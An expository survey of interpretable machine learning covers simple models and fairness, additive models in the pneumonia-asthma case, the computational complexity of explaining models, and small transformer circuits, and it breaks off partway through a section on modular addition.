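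When an input is removed so that decisions will stop depending on it, decision-makers may guess it from the inputs that remain. "Ban-the-box" laws in the United States forbid employers to ask job applicants about criminal records. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) cites a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly where such laws took effect. One of the main interpretations is that some employers, no longer able to see an applicant's record, used race more to guess it.

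Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading application essays to simplify its ranking. Disadvantaged students who write well lose a way to show it. If strong essays are also rarer among disadvantaged students, because their schools had less money, then a student's background helps predict the quality of the unread essay. A college that cares only about picking the best students now has a reason to count a disadvantaged background against applicants.

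### A theorem about simple models and fairness

Kleinberg and Mullainathan turned this into a general result. In their model, a college or employer ranks applicants and admits the top fraction. Each applicant has a list of yes/no inputs and belongs to either an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's true value depends only on the inputs, not on the group, but good inputs are rarer in D. More exactly, for any two combinations of inputs, the ratio of A members to D members is higher among applicants with the higher-value combination. The proof also assumes that different sets of applicants never have exactly the same average value by coincidence.

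By their definition, a simple model sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the answers to some questions and ignores the rest. For example, one cell might contain everyone with a steady income and no missed payment. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, which is the cell's true average value. At least one cell has to mix applicants of different value, or the model would not simplify anything. Deleting inputs and using a short decision tree both create cells of this kind.

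They prove that for every such model there is a better one. At every admission rate, the better model admits people whose average value is at least as high, and it admits at least as many people from D. At some admission rate, it does strictly better on both.

In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, there are 1,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group D. Applicants are worth 1 if they have both x1 and x2, and close to 0 otherwise. In group A, 90% have x1 and 80% have x2. In group D, 10% have x1 and 20% have x2.

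| | group A | group D |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 360 | 10 |
| x1 only | 90 | 40 |
| no x1 | 50 | 450 |

A model that uses only x1 gives the 500 people in the top two rows the same score, 0.74. If the college fills 100 places by drawing lots among these people, it will admit on average 74 good applicants and 10 members of D. If it instead first admits the ten members of D who have both x1 and x2, then draws lots among the other 490 people for the remaining 90 places, it will admit on average about 76 good applicants and 17 members of D, an improvement on both counts.

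Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other theorem is about the incentive in the essay example. They prove that, under their assumptions, a simplified model that ignores group membership always becomes more accurate if group membership is added, at the expense of D. For example, the 450 members of A who have x1 have an average value of 0.8, while the 50 members of D who have it average only 0.2. If the college knows x1 and the group but not x2, it can admit 80 good applicants by taking only members of A. If it also knew x2, group membership would add no information.

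The theorem establishes only that some more complex model is better on both counts. A college with 370 places that knew both x1 and x2 would admit exactly the 370 good applicants, ten of them from D. The model with x1 alone would admit 37 from D on average, so in this case adding an input makes the outcome less equitable. The model that does better on both counts is designed to treat members of D differently from members of A with the same inputs, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan respond that the groups could be regions or kinds of school, which admissions offices often take into account openly, and that lawmakers ought to know what is lost by prohibiting such treatment.

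The definition of "simple" is also narrower than the everyday sense of the word. It does not cover the lender's formula, 2a + b − c, because the formula gives a score of 2 both to someone with only a steady income and to someone who answers "yes" to all three questions, and no list of fixed answers picks out only those two applicants. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a broader version, which covers any model that ignores group membership and gives some applicants of different value the same score, again their true average. If those two applicants differ in true value, the lender's formula becomes such a model when each score is replaced by the true average value of the applicants who share it. The theorem can therefore still apply to a model that keeps all the inputs and combines them in a simple way. The theorem also assumes that the true values are known. A builder who has to estimate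 them from a few hundred past cases may not be able to find the better model.

A common counterargument is that simple models promote fairness because people can check them, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't deny this. If a college admits students on x1 alone, an outsider can see that at once and object. The theorem compares the decisions that models lead to, and doesn't account for the chance that somebody will notice a bad decision.

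### Making a few inputs out of many

An expert can also condense inputs instead of deleting them. In *Daytime Arctic Cloud Detection Based on Multi-Angle Satellite Data with Case Studies*, Shi and colleagues (2008) wanted to find clouds over the Arctic, where cloud and snow are both white and cold. Their satellite photographed each place from several angles, which gave many numbers for each patch of ground. They replaced these with three: how well the views from different angles match, how the brightness changes with the angle, and how much the brightness varies within a small area. The first helps because a high cloud shifts against the ground when the camera moves, so the views match less well.

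With these three inputs, a standard statistical method called quadratic discriminant analysis was enough to classify clouds with high accuracy. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to the cloudy cases and one to the clear cases, then picks the one that makes a new case more likely. A person can say what each input means and roughly why it helps. But a computation outside the model still has to turn the photographs into these three numbers. Somebody who knew the physics had to invent that computation, and the same numbers would be useless for finding tumours.

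Condensing inputs can also make a model much less accurate. In an informal experiment on handwritten digits, one decision tree had five easy-to-understand inputs: the average brightness of the image, the brightness of the digit's outline, the number of corners, the width and the height. With at most three questions per image, it classified 33% of its training images correctly, and with at most ten it reached about 50%. Another tree used the 784 pixels directly and reached 50% with only three questions.

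Some of the describable tree's choices make sense. It classifies a very narrow digit as a 1, and it uses corners to tell a 4 from a 7. The pixel tree is just as short, and anyone can follow it from the top to an answer. It has at most seven branching points, so it uses at most seven pixels. But it isn't clear why those pixels are the right ones to check, or what a dark one means. In the terms used earlier, the pixel tree is simulatable but hardly decomposable. Seven inputs that mean nothing to a reader can therefore explain less than a larger number of meaningful ones. Neither tree is good at reading digits, though better hand-made inputs would surely have narrowed the gap in accuracy between them.

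### Letting each step see only a small patch

A model can also keep all its inputs while restricting which of them can interact. Brendel and Bethge (2019, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*) modified ResNet-50, a standard image network, to examine each small square patch of a photograph separately. The network scores how strongly each patch suggests each possible label. It then averages these scores over all the patches, regardless of their positions, and chooses the label with the highest average.

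BagNet is an additive model in which each term depends on a patch of the image instead of a single pixel. Two pixels can interact only if they fall in the same patch, so if a cat's ear and tail are too far apart to share one, the network can only add up the evidence from each. In return, anyone can see how much each patch contributed to the label, because the label's score is the sum of the patches' contributions. For an ordinary network, researchers have to estimate these contributions.

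Accuracy fell less than most people would have guessed. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard 224 × 224 image, BagNet's top five labels included the right one 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, BagNet matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Brendel and Bethge take this to suggest that deep networks improved on older methods mostly by better fine-tuning of similar strategies. They infer this from accuracy, but two models can be equally accurate and work differently.

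BagNet makes only part of the computation easier to understand. A 33 × 33 patch still has 1,089 pixels, each with three colour values, and a deep network turns these values into scores. Someone inspecting the model can see which patches counted in favour of "cat", but has to guess which features of those patches mattered.

### Inputs that settle one prediction

A model with thousands of inputs may need only a few of them for any one case. The sufficient reasons that came up with nearest neighbours make this exact, because each is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. The lender approves an applicant who has a steady income, has repaid a loan and has never missed a payment. Income alone is not a sufficient reason, because the lender refuses someone with a steady income who has missed a payment and never repaid a loan. Income plus the repaid loan is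 sufficient, and so is income plus the clean record. Even this tiny model therefore has two equally short and equally correct explanations for one decision.

Researchers usually can't get a guarantee over all possible inputs for a large network, so they settle for something weaker. *What made you do this?* (Carter et al., 2019) describes one such procedure. A program blanks out inputs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence least, until every input is blank. It then restores them in reverse order until the confidence passes a chosen threshold. The restored inputs are called the "sufficient input subset".

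The result depends on which value replaces a blanked input. If that value is 0, the procedure identifies income alone as sufficient for the lender's applicant, since 2 + 0 − 0 reaches the cutoff of 2. But 0 means "no missed payment", so the clean record is still helping the applicant even though the result leaves it out. Blanking out most of an image's pixels also produces a picture unlike any in the training data, so the procedure partly measures how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

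Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied a similar idea to language. They took networks that answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another, and repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left. One network was given a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was cut to just "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People shown such fragments could not work out the answers.

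Much the same happens with images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The networks stayed confident with 95% of the pixels hidden, even though people could make out nothing in the fifty or so scattered pixels that remained. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, pixels near the border were enough to train a network and to classify new images.

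Feng and colleagues lean towards blaming a fault in these networks, which were never trained to give low confidence on nonsense inputs. Carter and colleagues argue that the leftover pixels carry real statistical patterns, which also hold in the test images and can give high accuracy by themselves. If that is right, a sufficient subset can be very small and accurately reflect what the network does, yet still be useless to a person.

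Both groups found that changing the training helps. Feng and colleagues trained their networks further to be uncertain about the reduced fragments. Afterwards the networks needed more words to keep the same prediction, the remaining words made more sense to people, and accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. Carter and colleagues got some improvement by combining several networks and by hiding random pixels during training.

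## Classical models with simple internal computation

Statisticians used models with readable internal computation long before anyone had to interpret neural networks. Weighted sums, point scores, decision trees, rule lists and additive models can take more inputs than a person could consider at once, and a reader can still follow how they produce the output. Each type makes different things easy to see and becomes unreadable in a different way as it grows.

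### Weighted sums and point scores

In a weighted sum, raising a given input by one changes the output by the same amount for every applicant, so someone who knows the effect for one applicant knows it for all of them. The natural measure of the model's size is its number of nonzero weights.

A weight describes what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same, and people easily read more into it than that. Suppose a lender predicts how much borrowers will repay from their income and their rent, with all three quantities rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Repayment has a correlation of 0.5 with income and 0.3 with rent, and income and rent have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Least squares gives rent the weight

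(0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.28

and income a weight of 0.72. Borrowers with high rents repay more than average, because they tend to earn more. The weight on rent is negative because, among people with the same income, those with higher rents repay less. If the lender drops income from the model, the weight on rent becomes +0.3. Neither sign is a mistake, but a loan officer who takes −0.28 to mean that people in expensive flats are bad borrowers has misread the formula.

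Correlated inputs also make the weights unreliable, because the denominator of that fraction shrinks as the correlation grows. At a correlation of 0.99 the denominator is 0.02, so a small error in the numerator becomes an error fifty times as large in the weight. Two lenders with slightly different records could then fit models that make nearly the same predictions but have weights of opposite sign for the same input.

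A point score is a weighted sum that people can add up by hand, with a fixed number of points for each answer. Numerical inputs have to be cut into ranges first. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a model of this kind from about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines. It predicts from 23 inputs whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within two years. One input is a rating called the external risk estimate, which adds these points towards default:

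| external risk estimate | points |
|---|---|
| below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to below 71 | 1.017 |
| 71 to below 76 | 0.269 |
| 76 to below 81 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The training procedure builds this table from steps. Everyone with a rating starts at −1.094, and a rating below 81 adds 0.768, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748 and below 64 another 0.782. No step can be negative, so a better rating never raises the predicted risk. The table can fit a curved relationship that a single weight would miss, but the points change abruptly at each threshold. Going from 70 to 71 subtracts about 0.75 points, while going from 64 to 70 changes nothing.

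The full model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has its own small point score, which gives a probability of default. A second weighted sum then combines the ten probabilities, so a reader can check one group at a time. But there is some computation a reader can't see, because the external risk estimate itself combines other risk markers.

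### Trees and rules

A decision tree gives the same output to everyone whose answers lead to the same endpoint. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) describes how CART, a standard algorithm, grows a tree. CART tries every input and every possible cut-off in the data, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest error. It repeats this within each part, then prunes branches that add too little accuracy for their size.

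Decision trees are readable only when they are small, and their size can be measured in two ways. The depth is the largest number of questions needed to settle a single case, and the number of endpoints is how many paths someone would have to read to know the whole model. The number of endpoints can be far larger than the depth. A balanced tree with a billion nodes settles any case within 29 questions, so a clerk could easily process one applicant, but nobody could say what the tree does in general. Räz adds that a tree with no limit on its growth can fit any finite dataset exactly, however irregular.

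Some simple rules need enormous decision trees. Suppose a lender approves anyone who answers "yes" to at least 15 of 30 questions. This rule can be written in one line as a weighted sum. A tree that ends each path once the decision is certain has about 300 million endpoints, because each sequence of answers needs its own path. A diagram whose branches can rejoin needs only 240 question boxes, because it only has to track the number of "yes" and "no" answers so far.

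The path through a tree can also be misleading about a single case, because it can include answers that made no difference. The three-question lender, for example, refuses everyone without a steady income. Suppose its tree asks about missed payments first and income second. An applicant with a missed payment and no steady income is refused after both questions, but would have been refused without the missed payment too.

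In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. A reader who looks at the tenth rule alone can get it badly wrong, because it also depends on the first nine having failed. Rule sets avoid this problem because the order doesn't matter, and a case gets a "yes" if it meets any of the clauses. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) measure the size of a rule set by its clauses and conditions, and look for the best trade-off between size and accuracy. In their illustration, an applicant's credit risk is high if they have fewer than five accounts, or if they have at least seven and owe more than $1,000. A reader can easily apply this rule and notice the odd result that applicants with five or six accounts are never high-risk, however much they owe.

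Such rules are hard to find because twenty yes/no inputs allow about 3.5 billion clauses, since each clause can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore the input. The program starts with a small pool of clauses, searches for another that would improve the result, adds it and repeats. It also calculates a limit on how much better any other rule set could do on the training data.

### Additive models with pair terms

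An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Ordinary additive models were readable but significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions, according to Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, who therefore added a small number of terms for pairs of inputs. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

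where the first sum runs over the inputs and the second over the chosen pairs. A reader sees each f_j as a curve and each f_ij as a heat map. The training program fits the curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much they explain of what the curves got wrong. It keeps as many of the top pairs as improve predictions on data held back from training. Each curve and heat map averages zero over the training data, so deleting one leaves the average risk score as it was.

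The left-hand side is a risk score measured in log odds. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of 10%, and adding a point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the pneumonia model from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), being 86 adds about 0.35 to the score and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the score starts at −2.2 and nothing else about the patient changes it, the total is −0.85 and the predicted risk of death is 30%. A doctor could calculate this by hand, using a ruler to read the values off printed graphs and then adding them.

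### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a neural network's AUC (the chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

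Another program in the comparison learned rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and that care worked well. Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients whose survival depended on intensive care.

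The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also got especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

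About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It has 46 curves, one for each input, and ten heat maps, each for one of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The plots showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the rules had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, the researchers say they believe the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern, without anyone knowing.

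An expert can repair the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The right value is less clear. Zero treats asthmatics as average patients, but Caruana and colleagues say that without hospital care their risk is much higher than average. The records mostly show asthmatics who got intensive care, so the expert can't estimate the right value from them. Other inputs, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the same pattern, and changing the asthma term doesn't change their terms.

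Other curves led to discoveries about the data. The heart rate curve has a strange shape because 91% of patients have a recorded rate of 0 and none has a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though they say the second jump may not be real. Risk appears to drop after 100, where there are very few patients, and Caruana (2022) later removed the drop by requiring the curve never to fall. Readable curves let people notice such oddities, but explaining them takes medical knowledge and often more data.

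This kind of inspection gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a model with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. They showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, all six were for drugs, several of them cancer drugs, and together these terms more than tripled the odds of readmission. They report that fewer than a hundred terms usually matter for any one patient. A doctor can check those, but a mistake like the asthma one could go unnoticed for years if nobody looks at the graph that contains it.

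### Whether readable models have anything in common

Räz, a philosopher, concludes that no single thing makes these models understandable. He considers only whether a person can grasp the function f, not how training produced it or whether it is true of the world. Weighted sums are continuous and linear, while a small tree's output jumps between constant values and may rise, fall and rise again. The two families share only the functions that return the same value for every case. So no mathematical property such as smoothness can explain why both are readable.

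People also understand weighted sums and trees in different ways. A reader can start with a single weight in a weighted sum and build up to the whole model, because each weight has the same effect in every case. Readers can't infer a tree's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another, so they have to start with the whole partition of the input space and work down to the individual outputs.

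Räz identifies four things that make a function harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves, and interactions among more inputs. They don't combine into one scale of difficulty. For example, a small decision tree can have interactions among three or more inputs, but people can still follow it because the interactions take the form of yes/no questions.

The problem arises in practice with MARS, a method that adds up bent lines and products of bent lines. Its training procedure penalises complexity, but it needs separate penalties for each input and each bend, and no theory determines their relative size. A high penalty on bends produces a model closer to a weighted sum, and a low one produces a model more like a tree. Räz rejects some critics' suggestion that this makes the word "interpretability" meaningless, because for each kind of model one can state clearly what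 a person understands and how. That seems right, but there is still no general way to say whether ten curves are simpler than a tree with eight endpoints.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Complexity theory allows a more exact comparison. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* ranks models by the computing time needed to answer three questions about yes/no models with yes/no inputs: how few inputs would have to change to flip the output, what is the smallest sufficient reason (the fewest inputs whose values guarantee the output), and how many ways of filling in a partly known case give a "yes".

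| question | trees | linear classifiers | neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest change that flips the output | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| whether a given set is a sufficient reason | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| number of completions with a "yes" | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that experts believe are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P contains counting problems.

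A linear classifier is a weighted sum with a cutoff, like the lender's 2a + b − c ≥ 2. To find the smallest change that flips the output, a program ranks the inputs by how far changing each would move the score towards the cutoff, then changes them in that order until the output flips. An applicant with no steady income, no repaid loan and a missed payment scores −1. A steady income would raise the score to 1, and then changing either other answer would raise it to 2, so the smallest change is two answers. The program can use the same ranking to find the smallest sufficient reason, by fixing the most important inputs first.

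Trees do worse here because they have no such ranking. The benefit of fixing one answer depends on which others are already fixed, so finding the smallest set may mean trying a great many combinations. Checking any particular set is easy, though, because the program can follow every branch the set leaves open and test whether the endpoints all give the same prediction.

Counting the cases that lead to a given output is easier with a tree than with a weighted sum. If an applicant has a steady income and nothing else is known, three of the four possible applicants get approved. With a tree, a program can calculate this by adding up the share of cases that reach each "yes". With a weighted sum, it has to count the combinations that reach the cutoff, which is hard when the weights are long, arbitrary numbers but easy when they are small whole numbers. For example, thirty questions worth at most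 ten points each can give only 301 different totals. A program can add the questions one at a time and record how many combinations reach each total, which takes about 9,000 steps, instead of going through a table with a billion rows. Simple point scores are therefore easier for programs to analyze than other weighted sums, in addition to being easier for people to add up.

The paper also uses a finer measure to compare networks of different depths. If an unproven assumption about complexity classes holds, and the precision of the weights is limited, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

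Some questions about a whole model are hard to answer even when the model is a linear classifier. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers whether a given set of inputs always determines the output, whatever their values. Answering this requires finding out whether any combination of those values puts the score close enough to the cutoff for the remaining inputs to change the output. This resembles the classic hard problem of finding out whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total.

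These results support the common belief that trees and weighted sums are easier to understand than neural networks, but only to the extent that computing time is a good proxy for understanding. They concern how computing time grows with the size of the model, so a tree with a billion nodes still counts as easy. They also describe the worst case, and a given model may take far less time.

### When simple models vote

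Many of the most accurate models for tables of data are ensembles, which combine the votes of many simple models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles. All four questions are in the same complexity class for an ensemble of trees or linear classifiers as for a neural network. They stay hard even if every member is limited to a fixed small size, as long as the number of members is not limited.

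Most of the questions are easy again when there are only a few trees, because a program can go through every combination of endpoints. Three trees with 20 endpoints each have at most 20³ = 8,000 combinations, while a hundred such trees can have up to 20¹⁰⁰, a number with 131 digits. The smallest sufficient reason, however, is hard to find even for one tree.

Combining just two linear classifiers brings back the problem of the bills on the desk. Suppose one votes "yes" if a weighted total is at least T, the other votes "yes" if the same total is at most T, and a case needs both votes to pass. It then passes only if the total is exactly T.

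Bassan and colleagues say that their results concern computation, not human understanding, and what holds for one may not hold for the other. Doctors can read the curves in the pneumonia model even though the curves are sums of small trees, because each tree uses only one input and the program can merge all the trees for that input into one graph. Whether the trees mix inputs seems to matter more for readability than how many trees there are.

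### Whether readable models are less accurate

In her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that builders should design models to be readable from the start. As Räz summarises her view, in many cases this does not reduce accuracy. Rudin disputes the common view, which Caruana and colleagues start from, that people often have to choose between accurate models and intelligible ones.

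Explanations added afterwards can also confuse people. Chen, Rudin and colleagues describe a credit agency that praises a customer for using little credit but warns them that they have too few accounts. The customer can't tell whether to borrow more or less without knowing how the score is calculated.

In their test on the home equity data, the additive model was right 73.8% of the time. Here is how it compared with some of its rivals, with and without the step that cuts inputs into ranges:

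| model | original inputs | inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| neural network (best of six) | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The results varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so most of the differences in the last column are too small to matter. The ranges helped every kind of model, perhaps partly because the original data mark missing values with codes such as −9, which a model could treat as real quantities. The people who designed the additive model also ran the comparison, and someone trying hard to get the best results from a neural network might have done better with it.

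The hospital data give similar results. On pneumonia, the additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosting and 0.846 for a random forest. On readmission, both it and boosting had an AUC of 0.783. But splitting the inputs into ranges chosen by medical experts lowered its AUC on pneumonia by about 0.01, so splitting inputs doesn't always help. On the superconductor data, a random forest was far more accurate than an additive model.

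The home equity data came from the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a public contest that FICO and several partners ran in 2018. The additive model received a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award, though accounts of the contest sometimes give the impression that it won. FICO lists winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and the blog post *Model explanations via column generation* credits first place to IBM's rule sets, the method of Dash and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues tested that method on the same data, it was right 71.1% of the time, less often than the additive model. It was much worse at ranking applicants by risk, as expected, because its rules output only yes or no.

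FICO mainly judged how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to go through. The winner didn't need the highest accuracy, so the contest shows that experts found short rules useful but is weaker evidence about accuracy. FICO also didn't test whether credit applicants would have understood the explanations.

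*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives a more general argument for simple models. For any dataset, the models whose error is almost as low as the best one's are called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose 1,000 of the models under consideration are simple, and 1% of all the models are in the Rashomon set. If the simple models were scattered at random, the chance that none of them was in the set would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If only one model in a million were in the set, the chance that it contained a simple one would fall to about 0.1%.

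Simple models aren't a random sample, and it's usually impossible to count the Rashomon set of a complex kind of model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest that if very different methods reach similar accuracy, the set is probably large and it's worth searching for a simple model. The home equity results fit this description. However, a large set also makes it harder to learn about the world from a model, because several simple models may be equally accurate while relying on different inputs. Reading one of them closely won't reveal which inputs are real causes.

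Images and language have no such simple models. An additive model of a photograph would give each pixel a fixed effect, whatever surrounded it, so moving a cat a few centimetres to the left would change the evidence completely. Adding up separate scores for words gives "the dog bit the man" the same total as "the man bit the dog". Including terms for pairs of inputs doesn't solve the problem. Even a small image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and nobody could interpret a heat map for two pixels. Räz places deep neural networks at the difficult end of all four of his dimensions because they have many inputs, many parameters, complicated curves and interactions among many inputs.

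Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables in which each input already has a meaning, such as a person's age or debts, so the objection limits the claim's scope but doesn't refute it. BagNet is a partial exception for photographs, though it still needs a deep network to score each patch.

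## Small neural networks whose computation was worked out in full

Additive models can't handle language, but researchers can shrink the neural networks that do, or train them on tasks so small that a computer can check every possible input. A few teams have examined the weights of such networks and tried to describe their entire internal computation.

### Attention-only models, one layer at a time

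Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. Attention layers, each with several attention heads, then move information between positions in the text. At every position, a head computes the proportions in which to combine information from that position and all earlier ones, then adds the result to the vector there. A final set of weights turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

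Ordinary transformers have both attention layers and layers of neurons that process each position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with only attention layers, starting with no layers and adding one at a time.

With no layers, the model can use only the current token to predict the next one, so its whole computation amounts to a table with a score for every pair of tokens. For example, "Obama" gets a high score after "Barack". A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens makes about 2.5 billion pairs, which is too many to read, but a person could look up any one score and understand it completely.

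One attention layer lets the model combine the current token with an earlier one. In the text "She promised to keep it in", a head at "in" may give most of its weight to "keep", and the information from "keep" then raises the score of "mind" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call "keep … in mind" a skip-trigram because it has three tokens with a gap after the first. Two tables describe all the skip-trigrams of one head. The first shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the second shows how each earlier token changes the scores once the head attends to it.

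This split produces a predictable mistake. Suppose that the head also handles "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its effect has the form f1(keep, in) × f2(keep, mind), which can't represent every interaction among three tokens. The word-pair table could lower the score of "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables. The errors would have been hard to explain from the outputs alone.

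In one of the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, ten of the twelve heads mostly copied, raising the score of whichever token they attended to. Elhage and colleagues are careful about claiming to understand these models fully. They compare their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a large database. They understand each step, but each head has billions of table entries, far more than a person can keep in mind. In the terms used earlier, the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

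### What a second layer adds

Heads in a second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written into the vectors. The main use that Elhage and colleagues found for this is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text begins "Mrs Tandry smiled. Then Mrs", and that the invented name counts as one token. The model needs two steps to predict "Tandry":

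1. At the position of "Tandry", a first-layer head attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token, "Mrs", to the vector.
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in the second layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token. The position of "Tandry" matches, so the head copies "Tandry" and raises its score.

A one-layer model can't do this, because when its heads compute their attention, the vector for "Tandry" contains nothing about the word before it. The heads can copy a name only where such a name is generally likely. The two-layer method works for any repeated sequence. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

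The added ability makes the description longer. A model with one layer of twelve heads has 13 paths from input to output, one through each head and one that skips them all. The scores are the sum of the paths' contributions, so a reader can study each path separately. Two such layers give 13 × 13 = 169 paths, and three give 2,197. These counts treat the attention weights as given, but in a second layer those weights also depend on the first-layer heads, through both the token that attends and the tokens it attends to, so the table for one head is no longer enough to predict where that head will attend.

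The two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined used few of these possibilities. Only one first-layer head substantially affected where later heads attended, and most of the other heads still handled skip-trigrams. (They later corrected their diagram of these connections because of a software bug.) They also tried removing the two-head paths, and the model's predictions got only slightly worse. Disabling part of a network to see what changes is called ablation. They could therefore leave out most of the 169 paths, but they had to run experiments to learn this, because a model with two layers isn't guaranteed to use so few.

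### Addition on a circle

A task with two inputs avoids the curse of dimensionality. For example, addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so a computer can test a network on all of them.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on 30% of these questions. It had one attention layer with four heads, followed by a layer of 512 neurons. In total it had about 227,000 weights, or about 18 for each row of the table the network reproduces. The network soon memorised the training questions but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

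The method that the network had learned resembles adding hours on a clock. Each number becomes an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The steps are:

1. The first weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these values, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
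3. The last weights give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network does this for five frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. With only one frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. For 50 + 80 with a frequency of 14, the answer 17 scores 1, but 9 and 25 both score 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 17 scores 5 and the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, score only 2.59. The gap is larger because the five waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

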